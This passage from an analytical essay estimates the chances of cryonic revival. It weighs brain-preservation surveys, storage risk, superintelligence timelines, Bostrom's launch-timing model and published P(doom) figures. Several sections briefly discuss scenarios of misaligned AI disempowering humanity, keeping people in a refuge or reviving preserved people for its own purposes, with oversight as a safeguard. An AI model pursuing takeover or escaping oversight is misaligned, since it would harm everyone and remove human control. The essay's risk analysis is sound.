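Intelligence helps most when the same information exists in several places. In Drexler's example, three cells have each suffered one error in every million letters of their DNA. A machine that compares the three copies and goes with the majority will get a given letter wrong only about once in a trillion times. Every cell in the brain carries nearly the same DNA, so there are many copies to compare. But a person's pattern of neural connections exists only once. A superintelligence could learn from other brains what healthy synapses look like and use this to repair damaged ones, but it couldn't learn from them which of this person's neurons were connected.

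A single brain probably has some redundancy. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the cells still responded to much the same visual patterns. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) points out that cold makes the tiny spines on some neurons disappear, and that the spines grow back in the same places when the tissue warms, so something in the cell must record where they were. An AI that could read this record might recover connections that look lost under a microscope.

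Short-term memory would probably be lost. According to *Structural brain preservation*, it is more likely to depend on temporary states of cells, which present methods are unlikely to capture. A revived person might not remember the period just before death, though few people would mind losing those memories.

How long the structure lasts after death matters much more. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners when the brain's connections would become untraceable even with advanced future imaging and inference, assuming that cooling with ice or refrigeration begins within minutes. Most estimates of when this would be 50 per cent likely ranged from 3–6 hours to 2–5 days after the heart stops, with the greatest concentration between 12 and 24 hours. Most estimates of when it would be nearly certain ranged from 1–2 days to 5–10 days. The German woman's autopsy took place 20 hours after her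 death, within the period where the 50 per cent estimates were most concentrated.

The question is worded inconsistently, though. In one place, the threshold is the point at which tracing "at least 95%" of synapses becomes impossible, which is reached once slightly more than 5% are lost. In another, it is the point at which at least 95% of synapses become impossible to trace, which means nearly total loss. Respondents could reasonably have answered either version.

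Some scientists think that everyone now in storage is already beyond revival. Cathal O'Connell, a bioprinting researcher in Melbourne who answered the same question as Bostrom in 2018, said that everyone frozen so far had "essentially turned to mush" and would never be revived. That description doesn't fit easily with the biopsies of the 73-year-old man that Fahy's team vitrified, which showed largely intact cells. It may fit people who reached storage days after death, and no advance in AI will help anyone it does fit.

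### Filling the gaps from records

Some cryonicists hope that a superintelligence could make up for missing parts of a brain with other evidence about the person, such as their DNA and writings. For small gaps this seems reasonable. In Drexler's account, a patient whose stroke had destroyed part of the brain could receive healthy new tissue and would lose only the memories and skills that the old tissue held. Few people would say this patient had died. The patient could then relearn some of what they had forgotten from a diary, as anyone might.

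This idea is much less convincing when most of the information about the person has to come from records. Many different minds could have produced the same letters and emails, so an AI that built a mind from them would have to choose one, with no original to check it against. The AI might produce a likeness that believes it is the dead person.

Asking the likeness wouldn't show whether it was a faithful emulation or a skilful imitation. One practitioner in the 2025 survey noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would remain enthusiastic, "by definition of faithful emulation". A skilful imitation would express the same enthusiasm.

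Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive even as a perfect copy. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, an imaginary device that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. About 40 per cent called this death and 35 per cent called it survival. Someone rebuilt from old emails would be a much less accurate copy.

If a superintelligence could copy a person nearly as well from DNA and writings alone as it could with the brain too, storage would add very little, and people who chose cremation would have almost the same prospects. Defenders of cryonics can answer that a stored brain makes the copy better, and that paying for storage is strong evidence that the person wanted to come back. That evidence bears on whether anyone would choose to revive them, but it does nothing to recover lost memories. In a revival estimate,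 it makes sense to let records raise q a little for brains that are nearly complete, and to leave out people rebuilt almost entirely from records, since it is doubtful that the person who woke up would be the one who was preserved.

### What the surveys asked

Three surveys bear on these questions. None of them asked about superintelligence, and each took different things for granted.

| Survey | Probability that | Taken for granted | Answer |
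|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, 22 practitioners | Emulation will ever be able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 | Technology is mature and storage has lasted | Mean 62% |
| Same | Molecular nanotechnology will | Same | Mean 53% |
| Same | Conventional cell repair will | Same | Mean 23% |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 312 neuroscientists | A preserved brain holds enough to decode at least some long-term memories | Fixation and cooling succeeded under ideal conditions | Median 41% |
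| Same | An emulation could reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour | Same, plus recordings from other animals of the species | Median 40% |
| *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, 334 US physicians | Enough information remains that revival may be possible, even in the distant future | Brain structure is intact down to the synapses | Median 25.5% |

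The practitioners' figures are estimates of whether a route could revive *any* of the people preserved so far, so reviving only the best-preserved person would count. They already allow for lost information, so multiplying them by q would count that loss twice. The three figures also can't be added together, because one respondent could expect all three routes to work. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that cell repair received low estimates because its sensors might miss important details. Nanotechnology would scan about a thousand times more finely, and no respondent thought it unlikely to work on tissue preserved by either of the two main methods. Most of the doubt seems to be about whether anyone can build it.

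The same practitioners' estimates support the idea that lost information is the main technical obstacle. On average, they put the chance that preservation is adequate under ideal conditions at 62 per cent, the same figure they gave for emulation. They answered almost as if mature technology could revive anyone whose information had survived. The match may be partly luck, because the figures are averages of answers to differently worded questions. The respondents also work in the field, and McKenzie and colleagues expect them to be more optimistic than other scientists.

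The neuroscientists have less at stake. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran the survey between August and October 2024 and invited two groups: researchers who had published on how the brain physically stores memories, and people with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second responded. The invitation described a survey about memory and didn't mention preserving anyone, which should have made enthusiasts and sceptics less likely to respond disproportionately. The team asked respondents to imagine a laboratory animal's brain, so the answers don't cover the effect of hours of delay before a human is preserved.

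The median estimate for decoding memories was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 75 per cent and around 10 per cent, so relatively few neuroscientists held a middling view. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in connections and their strengths, but only 46 per cent agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the brain. Many thought this would also require recordings of brain activity. When the researchers supposed that such recordings existed for the same animal, the median for emulation rose from 40 to 62 per cent, but preserved people have left no such recordings. The median respondent gave human emulation an even chance by about 2125, but did not say how much help from AI this assumed.

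The researchers described to the physicians an elderly patient who was preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest and whose scans and biopsies showed an intact brain, including the distribution of key biomolecules. They asked how likely it was that "a significant amount" of the information behind memory and personality remained, such that revival might be technologically possible. The resulting figure, 25.5 per cent, is therefore not a probability of revival. The paper nevertheless refers to "25.5% revival success" and compares the figure with survival rates after resuscitation. When the researchers asked more simply whether preservation could plausibly allow some form of revival, 28 per cent of physicians found it plausible and 47 per cent implausible.

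McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra worked on all three surveys, and Kendziorra belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation. That is no reason to reject the results, but a survey by people with no connection to the field would be welcome.

### How much the capability assumption matters

The illustration shows how these disagreements would affect an estimate. Each row changes only the values named and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

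| Change to the illustration | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Capability in A rises from 0.9 to 1 | 13.8% |
| Capability in A and C falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the value in D | 4.8% |
| q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, close to the physicians' median | 6.3% |
| q is 0.10, the neuroscientists' lower cluster | 2.5% |
| q is 0.75, their higher cluster | 18.9% |

The estimate relies heavily on superintelligent science and would fall by more than half if superintelligence were no better at revival than a century of ordinary research. But someone who already accepts the argument would raise the estimate only slightly by becoming surer of it, because capability in A can rise only from 0.9 to 1. By contrast, q multiplies everything and could in principle take any value from 0 to 1.

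Even the physicians' figure assumes an intact brain. If a person had a 50 per cent chance of reaching storage with the brain intact, and no chance of revival otherwise, q would be about 0.13 and the total about 3 per cent. People who sign up can affect their chance of reaching storage with an intact brain, but they have very little influence over what a superintelligence will be able to do.

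## How the arrival date of superintelligence changes the estimate

A superintelligence that arrives a century from now might repair brains as well as one that arrives in 2030, but fewer preserved brains would be left for it to work on. The illustration handles this with k, the probability that a person is still in storage when revival would have to take place. To connect k to a date, suppose that a vault has the same chance h of failing in every year. The chance that it lasts T years is then

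k = (1 − h)^T

If vaults each have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, 82 per cent last 20 years, 61 per cent last 50 and 22 per cent last 150.

### The yearly risk of losing the vault

Nobody has measured h. In the survey by McKenzie and colleagues, practitioners put the chance that the storage organisation fails at 33 per cent, over a storage period of unstated length. Spread evenly, that is 0.4 per cent a year over a century or 0.8 per cent a year over fifty years. A rate of 1 per cent a year allows for some additional risk from wars, bans and the collapse of civilisation.

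Alcor's record doesn't narrow down the annual risk of closure much. An organisation founded in 1972, as Alcor was, would have had a 58 per cent chance of reaching 2026 if the risk were 1 per cent a year, and a 34 per cent chance if it were 2 per cent, so Alcor's survival is unsurprising at either rate. An estimate based only on organisations that are still open would also be too low, because it leaves out the ones that closed.

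The illustration's invented values fit a rate of about 1 per cent a year. In scenario A, k is 0.9, the result of ten years at that rate. In scenario D, k is 0.4, which implies a rate of 0.9 per cent a year if the wait is exactly a century, or 0.6 per cent if it is 150 years. The table changes only the wait in scenario A.

| Years in storage before revival, scenario A | k | Total estimate |
|---|---|---|
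| 5 | 0.95 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 12.6% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 11.5% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 8.9% |

Moving the arrival of superintelligence from five years away to fifty lowers the estimate by about a third. Halving q, the chance that the brain still holds enough information, would lower it more.

The date matters more if it changes which scenario a person expects. Someone certain that superintelligence would arrive within the century would drop scenario D, and the total would rise to 15.6 per cent if the other three scenarios kept their proportions. Only D would remain for someone certain that it wouldn't arrive, and the total would be 3.6 per cent.

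### Revival forecasts and AI forecasts

Practitioners expect a long wait. McKenzie and colleagues asked them when someone would publish a credible account of reversible cryopreservation in a human patient, including recovery to a long and healthy life. Of the 19 who gave a date by which they thought this 50 per cent likely, 15 chose 2070–2100 or earlier. When asked for a date by which it was 90 per cent likely, 14 of 20 answered "after 2100" or "never".

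They were more hopeful about the intermediate steps. Sixty per cent gave even odds that someone would cryopreserve a mammal's brain and recover more than an hour of lifelike electrical activity from it by 2030–2040. Eleven of 20 gave even odds for a whole laboratory animal by 2040–2050.

Most forecasts of advanced AI made in late 2026 give much earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Others expect a longer wait, including the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert.

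The two groups were forecasting different events, so the gap between their dates doesn't show that the practitioners are decades too pessimistic. They may be, since they answered in the first half of 2025, before most of the recent progress in AI. But reversible cryopreservation is a procedure for future patients, which its designers would choose because they could undo it. People already in storage were preserved with older methods, often after hours of delay, so the first success wouldn't show how to revive any of them. Emulation might also revive some of them before anyone achieves reversible cryopreservation.

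The AI forecasts also stop short of revival, covering only when AI will match experts or automate their work. A brain repair method might need decades of experiments after that. It's unclear how much the practitioners had already allowed for AI, though at least one had considered it, writing that they "expect AI-related crises to develop faster than revival/uploading progress".

The storage term depends on the whole interval from a person's preservation to the first working method. Suppose someone dies in 2030, superintelligence arrives in 2035 and the laboratory work takes another thirty years. The wait is 35 years and k is 0.70. If superintelligence arrived in 2045 instead, k would fall to 0.64. If it arrived in 2035 but the laboratory work took only five years, k would rise to 0.90. An estimate that includes an arrival date but leaves out the time for research afterwards will usually be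 too high.

### Less time in storage, more upheaval

*Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, argues in its opening post that cryonics is less attractive if superintelligence is near and dangerous. The post begins with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who urged parents in 2010 to sign their children up for cryonics and grew quieter about it as his estimate of the risk from AI rose. The post's author had expected some other supporters to change their minds publicly, but hadn't seen any do so.

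According to one reply, extinction risk and an early arrival have opposite effects on the chance of revival. A high risk of extinction lowers it, because a vault is no protection against an AI that kills everyone. An early arrival raises it, because society has to stay stable enough to look after the vault for only a few years instead of many decades. The counterargument was that an early arrival also means faster social change, and so less stability in those few years.

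Both effects can go into the storage term if the risk has two parts, a yearly one and a single one for the transition itself:

k = (1 − h)^T × s

Here s is the chance that a vault still running when the AI transition begins also survives it. One participant in the discussion suggested a similar division, into risk that comes with time and risk that comes with technology. If the risk divides this way, a short wait for the transition helps someone who is about to die, because the yearly risk has less time to build up, while the technological risk has to be faced whenever the transition comes.

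That last step assumes that s is the same for an early transition as for a late one, but a rushed transition might well be rougher, which would lower s. If a vault has a 1 per cent risk of failure each year, it has a 95 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty. Arrival in five years is therefore better for people in storage than arrival in fifty, unless the rush lowers s by more than about 36 per cent. Compared with arrival in twenty years, a 14 per cent fall in s would cancel the benefit. As far as the vault is concerned, superintelligence in five years is probably better than in fifty, but it is unclear whether it is better than in twenty.

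These figures leave out the chance that a rushed superintelligence is misaligned. Including it would move probability from scenario A to B and C, which could easily outweigh the benefit of a shorter time in storage. If a wait of five years instead of ten also meant that A's probability fell from 0.40 to 0.35 and B's rose by the same amount, the total would drop from 12.6 to 11.7 per cent despite the lower storage risk.

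In another LessWrong discussion, annabelle asked how cryonics could make sense when the risk of extinction is high. An Alcor member agreed that a higher risk makes cryonics a worse deal. Another reply pointed out that people still save and study for a future that AI might prevent. If everyone dies, not signing up will only have saved money, so the decision depends mostly on the futures where someone survives. That seems right, but the money is the whole cost of signing up, and a person who expects to live only a few more years may have better uses for it.

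One participant in the 2025 discussion argued that people who expect either doom or abundance soon have less reason to save for retirement, so they can more easily afford cryonics. Another replied that the same beliefs also make cryonics less valuable, and that the money would be better spent on a holiday.

### Who is likely to die before it arrives

A person gains from preservation only if they die before medicine could have saved them, so an early arrival of superintelligence has opposite effects on the young and the old. The table gives rough chances of dying before superintelligence arrives, counted from 2026. These are rounded from recent US death rates and don't account for medical progress before then.

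| Superintelligence arrives in | A 30-year-old dies first | A 90-year-old dies first |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | under 1% | about 50% |
| 2040 | about 3% | about 99% |
| 2080 | about 50% | almost certainly |

In scenario A of the illustration, a preserved person has a 28 per cent chance of revival. If aligned superintelligence arrives in 2030 and soon makes death from illness and ageing rare, signing up today adds less than 0.3 percentage points to a 30-year-old's chance of reaching that future and about 14 points to a 90-year-old's. If it arrives in 2080, signing up adds about 14 points for the 30-year-old and about 28 for the 90-year-old, though the 90-year-old would probably spend far longer in storage.

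The young person's 0.3 points are probably too high. People who die young often die suddenly, with no standby team at the bedside, and an unexpected death is more likely to lead to an official investigation. Averaged across respondents of all ages, the practitioners' estimates were 25 per cent for the chance that such an investigation delays preservation for too long and 34 per cent for the chance that nobody notices the death soon enough.

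One participant in the 2025 discussion had written a script to calculate the costs and benefits of signing up at each age. When they set longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine starts adding at least a year of life expectancy per year, to 2030, the expected value was negative at every age. It was still negative when they changed the existential risk before 2035 to 40 per cent.

This result is to be expected for the young but hard to believe for the very old. The script used a 5 per cent chance of resuscitation and a lifespan of about 4,000 years for those who reach the new medicine. A 90-year-old with an even chance of dying before 2030 would therefore gain 100 years of expected life (half of 5 per cent of 4,000 years). That would be worth less than the fees only if the script discounted the future steeply or deducted a great deal for failed preservation.

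### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Governments and companies can change the arrival date by speeding AI up or slowing it down. For people who expect to die before a slower schedule delivers its cures, that choice could determine whether they live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, with ordinary mortality as the condition.

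The simplest model in the paper offers two options, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly a life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at a constant 0.07 per cent the average remaining life is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

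(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

That tolerance for risk comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The model also assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth, though Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. Later models in the paper account for this reluctance.

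The model also includes the option of waiting while safety research continues. In one version, the risk from launching starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. The wait that maximises life expectancy is then about eight months, or 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but in the model 2.5 per cent of the living die in each year of delay.

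*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom doesn't endorse this view as the whole of ethics, and says the models don't by themselves support any policy. In the comments on the forum version, Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than years of healthy life, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end.

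Another commenter calculated how a little concern for future generations would change how long people would wait. With a 20 per cent starting risk, waiting eight months gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations would wait 11 years and could still expect to live for 1,008. The eight-month answer therefore changes easily, since a fairly small sacrifice would allow a delay more than ten times as long.

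### Preservation as a reason to wait

The argument for an early launch depends on death being final for everyone who dies during the delay, a premise that cryonics would weaken. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that wider use of biostasis could relieve the time pressure some people feel to develop advanced AI before they die of old age. Alex P had similarly argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who hope AI will cure ageing may resist slowing AI down, and that visible progress in ageing research by other means would give them less reason to.

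Several commenters asked why Bostrom's paper left out brain preservation. One of them, quetzal_rainbow, observed that Bostrom's reasoning makes a good case for cryonics if the probability of doom is replaced by the probability of cryonics failing, which would kill nobody else.

A small change to the simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a person who declines the launch lives out their 40 years and then has a chance r of later revival into the same 1,400-year life. Their life expectancy without a launch is 40 + 1400r, so launching is better for them only when

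(1 − x) × 1400 > 40 + 1400r

and the highest acceptable risk is

x = 1 − 40/1400 − r

Each additional percentage point of r therefore lowers the risk worth accepting by one percentage point. The values of r below come from the illustration and, like the rest of it, are invented.

| If nobody launches now | r | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No preservation | 0 | 97% |
| Superintelligence never comes | 3.6% | 93.5% |
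| All four scenarios remain possible | 12.6% | 85% |
| Aligned superintelligence is certain to come later | 28% | 69% |

Cryonics makes a stronger case for delaying superintelligence than for never building it. If superintelligence is delayed until it is safe, preserved people eventually get the same help as the living. A permanent ban leaves only scenario D, so the alternative to launching is just slightly better than it was in Bostrom's model. Anyone who recommends cryonics as a hedge while calling for a permanent ban is therefore relying on the scenario in which cryonics helps least.

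Even 69 per cent is an enormous risk. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would require an r of 87 per cent, above the 85 per cent that Merkle gives assuming a good future. Preservation can make the person-affecting case for launching less extreme, but that case would support ordinary caution only if revival were very likely or the extra centuries counted for less.

The second of those is quite plausible. Under the formula, taken literally, a 3.6 per cent chance of revival is worth 50 years of life, more than the 40 years the person would otherwise have, but not many people would give up those 40 years for it. If both the launch and a later revival led to only 60 years of life, the threshold would fall from 33 per cent to 21 per cent as r rose from zero to 12.6 per cent. The drop is the same 12.6 points as with 1,400 years, but it removes more than a third of the acceptable risk instead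 of about an eighth.

In the timing model, preservation lengthens the best wait before launching superintelligence, because some of the people who die during the delay can be revived. This assumes that everyone who dies before the launch goes into storage, and that each has a 28 per cent chance of revival if the launch succeeds and none if it fails. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to about three and a half years. With a 50 per cent starting risk, it rises from 9.4 years to about 13. In the first case, the longer wait reduces the risk at launch considerably, from 19 to 14 per cent, even though most of the people in storage would probably never be revived.

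Almost nobody who dies goes into cryonic storage. In a reply to quetzal_rainbow, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for people alive today, but thought longevity medicine would be better. Bostrom saw "at least a somewhat decent chance" that present preservation methods already work, but considered the social obstacles formidable because hardly anyone has taken up cryonics in decades of trying. The prospect of being cut off from their time and friends also puts people off.

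About 170,000 people die every day, while Alcor has stored 252 in total. One participant in the 2025 discussion guessed that a few thousand people worldwide have signed up for preservation. Those people can reasonably use a positive r in the formula when considering their own interests. For nearly everyone else r is zero, so a government that delayed AI today couldn't count on preservation to make up for the deaths during the delay.

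## The probability that the AI transition ends in catastrophe

In the illustration, scenario B, in which humanity dies out and preserved people are destroyed, has an invented probability of 20 per cent. Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI range from under 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent. These estimates are often answers to different questions, none of which is about what would happen to preserved people.

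### Surveys and forecasts

The most often cited figure is 5 per cent, the median answer in a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In that survey, conducted in October 2023, 1,321 respondents gave a probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2 per cent, higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

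Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that framing the questions around extinction favours that worry. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, partly answers this in its *FAQ*, which says that each respondent saw two of four differently worded questions. The median answer was 5 per cent on three of the questions and 10 per cent on the other. The exact wording therefore made little difference, but all four questions mentioned something like extinction, which was what the critics objected to.

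The choice of respondents makes more difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked nearly the same question before it began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent. The researchers' answers are also three years old. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development, so their estimates may well have risen.

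The question also combines two outcomes that a cryonicist needs to separate. Extinction mostly falls under scenario B, while disempowerment could leave a vault running under scenario C. The illustration gives B and C a combined probability of 35 per cent, far above the researchers' median. The total would rise from 12.6 to 17.9 per cent if that probability were 5 per cent and the other scenarios were scaled up, and would fall to 9.9 per cent if it were 50 per cent.

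*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent figures from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gives a 10 per cent chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This definition of catastrophe excludes a loss of control that kills no one, and it includes disasters that most people would survive but a cryonic storage facility might not.

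### Individual estimates

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gives the lowest, under 0.01 per cent. Of two other pioneers, Yoshua Bengio gives 20 per cent and Geoffrey Hinton 10–20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25 per cent, Yudkowsky over 95 per cent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.9 per cent.

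These estimates don't all describe the same event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio estimating the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei estimating the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Some people could survive either outcome. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do mean that everyone dies, but the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. Someone could accept it and still think humanity has a fair chance if they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

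High estimates have become more common in public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who until recently was more anxious about climate change than about AI, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30 per cent chance within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles.

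Several writers think such numbers are worthless. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)* (the probability of doom), suggests that people who find the considerations too hard to keep track of make up a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that no data supports Hubinger's figure, but misreports it as the chance of extinction by 2030. Hubinger's figure covers a decade, which ends about six years later. There are no past AI transitions to count, a complaint More also made about most of Harris's terms, but any estimate of revival still has to assume something about extinction.

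AI models' estimates are not useful as independent evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the 2023 survey question, and the middle 90 per cent answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models agreed much more closely than the researchers did, but Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published polls and other human writing. Eighteen per cent mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in their explanations.

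### Four ways to survive

A more useful approach is to ask how humanity might get through. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
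- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so P(doom) is the product of their probabilities of failure, each given that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of working, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of working, P(doom) is 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.01 per cent. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each safeguard therefore produce very large disagreements about P(doom).

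Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance can get below that only by believing that alignment or oversight would work more than three times in four. Their "doom" includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful choice over one's life within a few thousand years, but not a world where AI holds political power and leaves people alone.

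The prospects of preserved people depend on which of the four saves everyone else.

A technical plateau leaves the preserved in scenario D. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues for something like a plateau. He accepts that AI systems can now improve parts of their own machinery, but sees no sign of a self-sustaining process. He compares this to biologists' ability to make many components of a cell but not to assemble them into a living one. Cappelen and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that catastrophe may not require runaway improvement, because millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could be dangerous enough. If Klainerman is right, the living are safer. The preserved would have a long wait, though it might be shorter than in the illustration, since an AI too weak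 to overthrow humanity could still be very useful in brain research.

A ban also leads to scenario D, and some bans would be worse for the preserved than others. The mildest one that Cappelen and colleagues consider allows today's systems and forbids anything stronger. The most radical outlaws programming languages, which would rule out whole brain emulation along with AI. They think an accident is one of the likelier triggers for a ban, and that a larger accident is more likely to persuade people. Preserved people would then have to stay preserved through both the accident and the long wait afterwards. A temporary ban would be much better for them, and the proposed agreement quoted above is, by its title, aimed at the *premature* creation of superintelligence.

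Scenario A requires much more than the alignment needed for human survival, though the two sound similar. An AI that pursued only mathematics, or flew off into space, would spare humanity without reviving anyone. Cappelen and colleagues also count as alignment the stories in which AI takes the Earth and keeps people in something like a wildlife refuge, or in which people escape to Mars. The refuge story belongs in scenario C, and in the Mars story revival would be possible only if someone took the vault along.

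Oversight keeps people in charge of powerful AI, which they could use for revival if they trusted it enough. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts want tighter oversight in response to the incidents so far. The main argument against relying on oversight is that small risks add up over thousands of years, but this argument is weaker for someone in storage, who needs oversight to last only until revival. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent each year, oversight would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. After revival, the person would face the remaining risk like everyone else.

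### Why lower risk can mean a lower chance of revival

The table combines these stories with the illustration by adding a revival estimate to each of five sets of beliefs from Cappelen and colleagues. In the table, a preserved person has a 28 per cent chance of revival if alignment or oversight succeeds (as in scenario A), a 3.6 per cent chance under either plateau (as in scenario D), and no chance if humanity is destroyed. The table omits scenario C, which adds little to the total.

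| Set of beliefs | P(doom) | AI plateaus | Powerful AI, humanity survives | Revival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 99% | 1% | 3.8% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 75% | 19% | 8.0% |
| Alignment fan | 22% | 28% | 50% | 15.3% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 48% | 34% | 19% | 6.5% |
| Pessimist | 66% | 19% | 15% | 5.0% |

The strong optimist is almost sure that humanity will survive but gets the lowest revival estimate of the five, because that optimism rests almost entirely on AI never becoming powerful, and in the illustration revival depends mostly on powerful AI. The alignment fan's probability of doom is more than three times the moderate optimist's, but their revival estimate is almost twice as high.

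The alignment fan's estimate of 15.3 per cent also depends on the assumption that AI with harmless goals will help. If such AI ignored people instead, leaving the preserved with scenario D's chances, the estimate would fall to 6.4 per cent with the same P(doom).

The risk of extinction from AI therefore isn't an ordinary deduction, like the chance that an ambulance is late. Removing the risk of a late ambulance can only help revival, but removing the danger of superintelligence might also remove the science it would produce. Removing scenario B from the illustration and keeping everything else in proportion raises the total from 12.6 to 15.7 per cent, while removing superintelligence altogether leaves only D's 3.6 per cent.

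The panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also linked greater AI capability to greater risk. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and a 2 per cent chance if AI remains a capable assistant. In the lower-risk scenario, however, people would have to work out brain repair largely by themselves.

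With the illustration's numbers, someone already in storage has better prospects with superintelligence than without it unless the chance that it destroys everyone exceeds about 83 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on how capable ordinary science is of revival. If a century of ordinary science were as capable as superintelligence, so that capability in D rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the threshold would drop to 49 per cent. Both thresholds reflect only the interests of people in storage. Living people have the rest of their lives to lose, and their interests should count for far more in any decision about building superintelligence.

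### Whether extinction matters to the choice

Some cryonicists argue that a person deciding whether to sign up can ignore extinction, because if AI kills everyone, that person will be dead either way. In a LessWrong discussion that annabelle started in October 2025, one commenter said that people who are never revived lose only the hope of coming back. Annabelle replied that signing up could still be a poor use of effort if the good outcome was becoming less and less likely.

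Both are right, because they are making different comparisons. The net value of signing up is roughly

(1 − B) × r × V − cost

where B is the probability of scenario B, r is the chance of revival if B doesn't happen, and V is the value of the revived life. A higher B shrinks the benefit but can't make it negative. If preservation were free, and the revived life worth having, it would beat burial at any risk of extinction short of certainty. But preservation costs money and effort, and those don't shrink in proportion to the benefit.

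An early catastrophe would somewhat reduce the total cost of cryonics for people who pay annually. At Kaufman's figure of $300 a year, someone who starts paying in 2026 and dies in a catastrophe that kills everyone in 2036 will have spent $3,000, compared with $12,000 over forty years. Someone who is already dying and pays for everything at once would save nothing.

How much extinction risk weakens the case for cryonics also depends on what else the money would buy. The risk reduces the value of a pension about as much as it reduces the value of cryonics, but it doesn't reduce the value of taking time off with family this year. Someone who becomes more worried about extinction therefore has a reason to spend more on the present, but not to choose a pension over cryonics.

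The argument for ignoring extinction also applies only to scenario B. Annabelle also worried that a misaligned AI might revive cryopreserved people for its own purposes, while people who had been buried would stay dead.

### Planning across four futures

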